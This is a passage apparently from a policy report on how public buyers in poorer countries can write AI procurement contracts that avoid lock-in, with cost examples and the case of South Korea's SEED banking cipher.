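Designing a tool around current conditions also limits what it can do. A voice service for basic phones can reach farmers this year, but it can't analyze a photo of a diseased leaf. If a ministry treats the service as a reason to delay electricity or better connections, farmers and clinics will wait longer for better tools. The World Bank warns that AI may widen the productivity gap between rich and poor countries where electricity and good connections are missing. It says "good enough" should be "a floor to build on, not a ceiling".

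Purchasing rules can become a ceiling, as India's investment limit was. The Bank's advice to reward tools that run offline makes sense for a clinic with a poor connection. But if a ministry makes offline operation a permanent condition, it will rule out a better cloud system even after the clinic gets a reliable connection. The ministry could instead require tools to keep working through outages as long as those its clinics have now, and update the required duration every year.

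### Five-year contracts and fast-changing models

A public buyer may need a year to write its requirements, invite bids and sign a contract, which may then run for three to five years. In 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a ministry takes a year to install a closed model, an open one at least as capable will probably be available before the first clinic uses it.

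Suppose a ministry signed a five-year contract in March 2023 for an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had just released to developers at $2 per million tokens. With 12,000 consultations a year, the clinic in the previous section would have paid $72 a year for the model. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which would have cost the clinic $8 a year. It correctly answered 82 percent of a standard set of exam questions in English, compared with about 70 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It could also take in about 96,000 words at a time, enough for a long treatment guideline, while the older model could take in about 3,000.

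The gap was wider in African languages, where GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored almost twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo in the tests described earlier. In December 2026 the ministry's contract would still have more than a year to run. The extra fees would be trivial, but clinics would have received worse advice than necessary for most of the contract.

Narrow tools age more slowly, though they can still improve a great deal, as Nuru did between its 2018 and 2020 versions.

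Switching to a much better model may not be worth the cost. Suppose a clinic handles 12,000 consultations a year, and a new model gives the right advice in three more of every 100. Testing the model and retraining staff costs $2,400. The clinic gets 360 more correct answers a year, and if staff act on a third of them, 120 patients get better treatment, at a cost of $20 each in the first year. Now suppose a town hall that uses AI to route 12,000 letters a year gets the same improvement for the same $2,400. It avoids 360 mistakes a year. If each takes a clerk five minutes to fix, the town saves 30 hours, worth $300 at $10 an hour, and needs eight years to recover the cost.

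### Who has moved on, and who got stuck

Some organisations have replaced simple tools with more capable ones. Penda Health moved from decision trees to AI Consult, which could use the electronic records that the trees had relied on. The Kenyan service PROMPTS added a language model to its help desk, and more than three million people have enrolled, according to the World Bank. The Sierra Leonean chatbot switched to a newer model without teachers having to learn anything new.

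Each of these organisations had people who could change the software. None is a public clinic or school that had to replace a tool through its own tender, which would be a harder test.

South Korea's online banking shows how a sensible local tool can become hard to abandon. In the late 1990s, American export rules kept strong encryption out of web browsers sold abroad. South Korea's information security agency designed its own cipher, SEED, and banks distributed it as an add-on that worked only in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The United States relaxed its rules in 2000, and browsers elsewhere soon had strong encryption built in. But Korean rules still required customers to use government-approved certificates for online banking and larger purchases, and these relied on similar add-ons. Companies earned money from the certificates, and millions of customers were used to installing the software.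 The government dropped the requirement for online shopping in 2014 and ended the certificates' special legal status only in December 2020.

The cipher was a reasonable answer to the problem Korea faced in 1998, but it was a mistake to require that particular method without setting a date to review the rule. A country that requires its hospitals to use a national AI model could make the same mistake.

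### Contract terms that keep upgrading possible

A public buyer can use its contracts to create some of the missing pressure to move to better tools. The contracts need terms that let the buyer change the model, keep its data and find out when a better option exists.

| What the buyer puts in the contract | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The performance it requires, without naming a model | A new tender each time a better model appears |
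| Its ownership of records, corrections and test cases, with a full export once a year | Loss of data when it changes suppliers |
| Fixed dates for testing the current model against alternatives | Years of use without noticing better options |
| One-year terms that it can renew up to four times | A five-year commitment to an outdated tool |
| A price that falls when the public price of the model falls | Payment at 2023 rates in 2026 |
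| A few weeks in which both versions run side by side | A sudden failure on the day of the change |

The buyer should keep the test cases from the supplier, which could otherwise tune its model to pass them. It should also test the yearly export by loading the files into another program, because a supplier can technically meet the contract with files that no competitor's software can open.

Suppose a ministry tests its current model and a newer one every six months on the same 500 local cases. If the current model gets 84 percent right and the newer one 90 percent, the improvement is probably real, because chance could shift the difference by about four points either way. A two-point difference could easily be luck. At the grading speed and pay assumed in the previous section, checking both sets of answers costs about $670, or less than $7 for each of 100 clinics.

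The contract should also specify what happens after the test. For example, if an alternative at a similar price beats the current model by five points or more, the supplier has three months to switch to it or match it. If the supplier does neither, the ministry can leave without a penalty. The five-point minimum keeps staff from learning a new system for a trivial gain. The ministry should also set money aside for the switch, perhaps a tenth of the yearly budget, because it can't leave if it can't pay for a replacement.

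A company that builds a tool for a rare language may not recover its costs under a one-year contract, so it will charge more or not bid. The ministry could pay separately for the language data and the initial development, keep ownership of both, and use one-year contracts only for running the service. The company would then take less risk, and the ministry could reuse the data with the next model.
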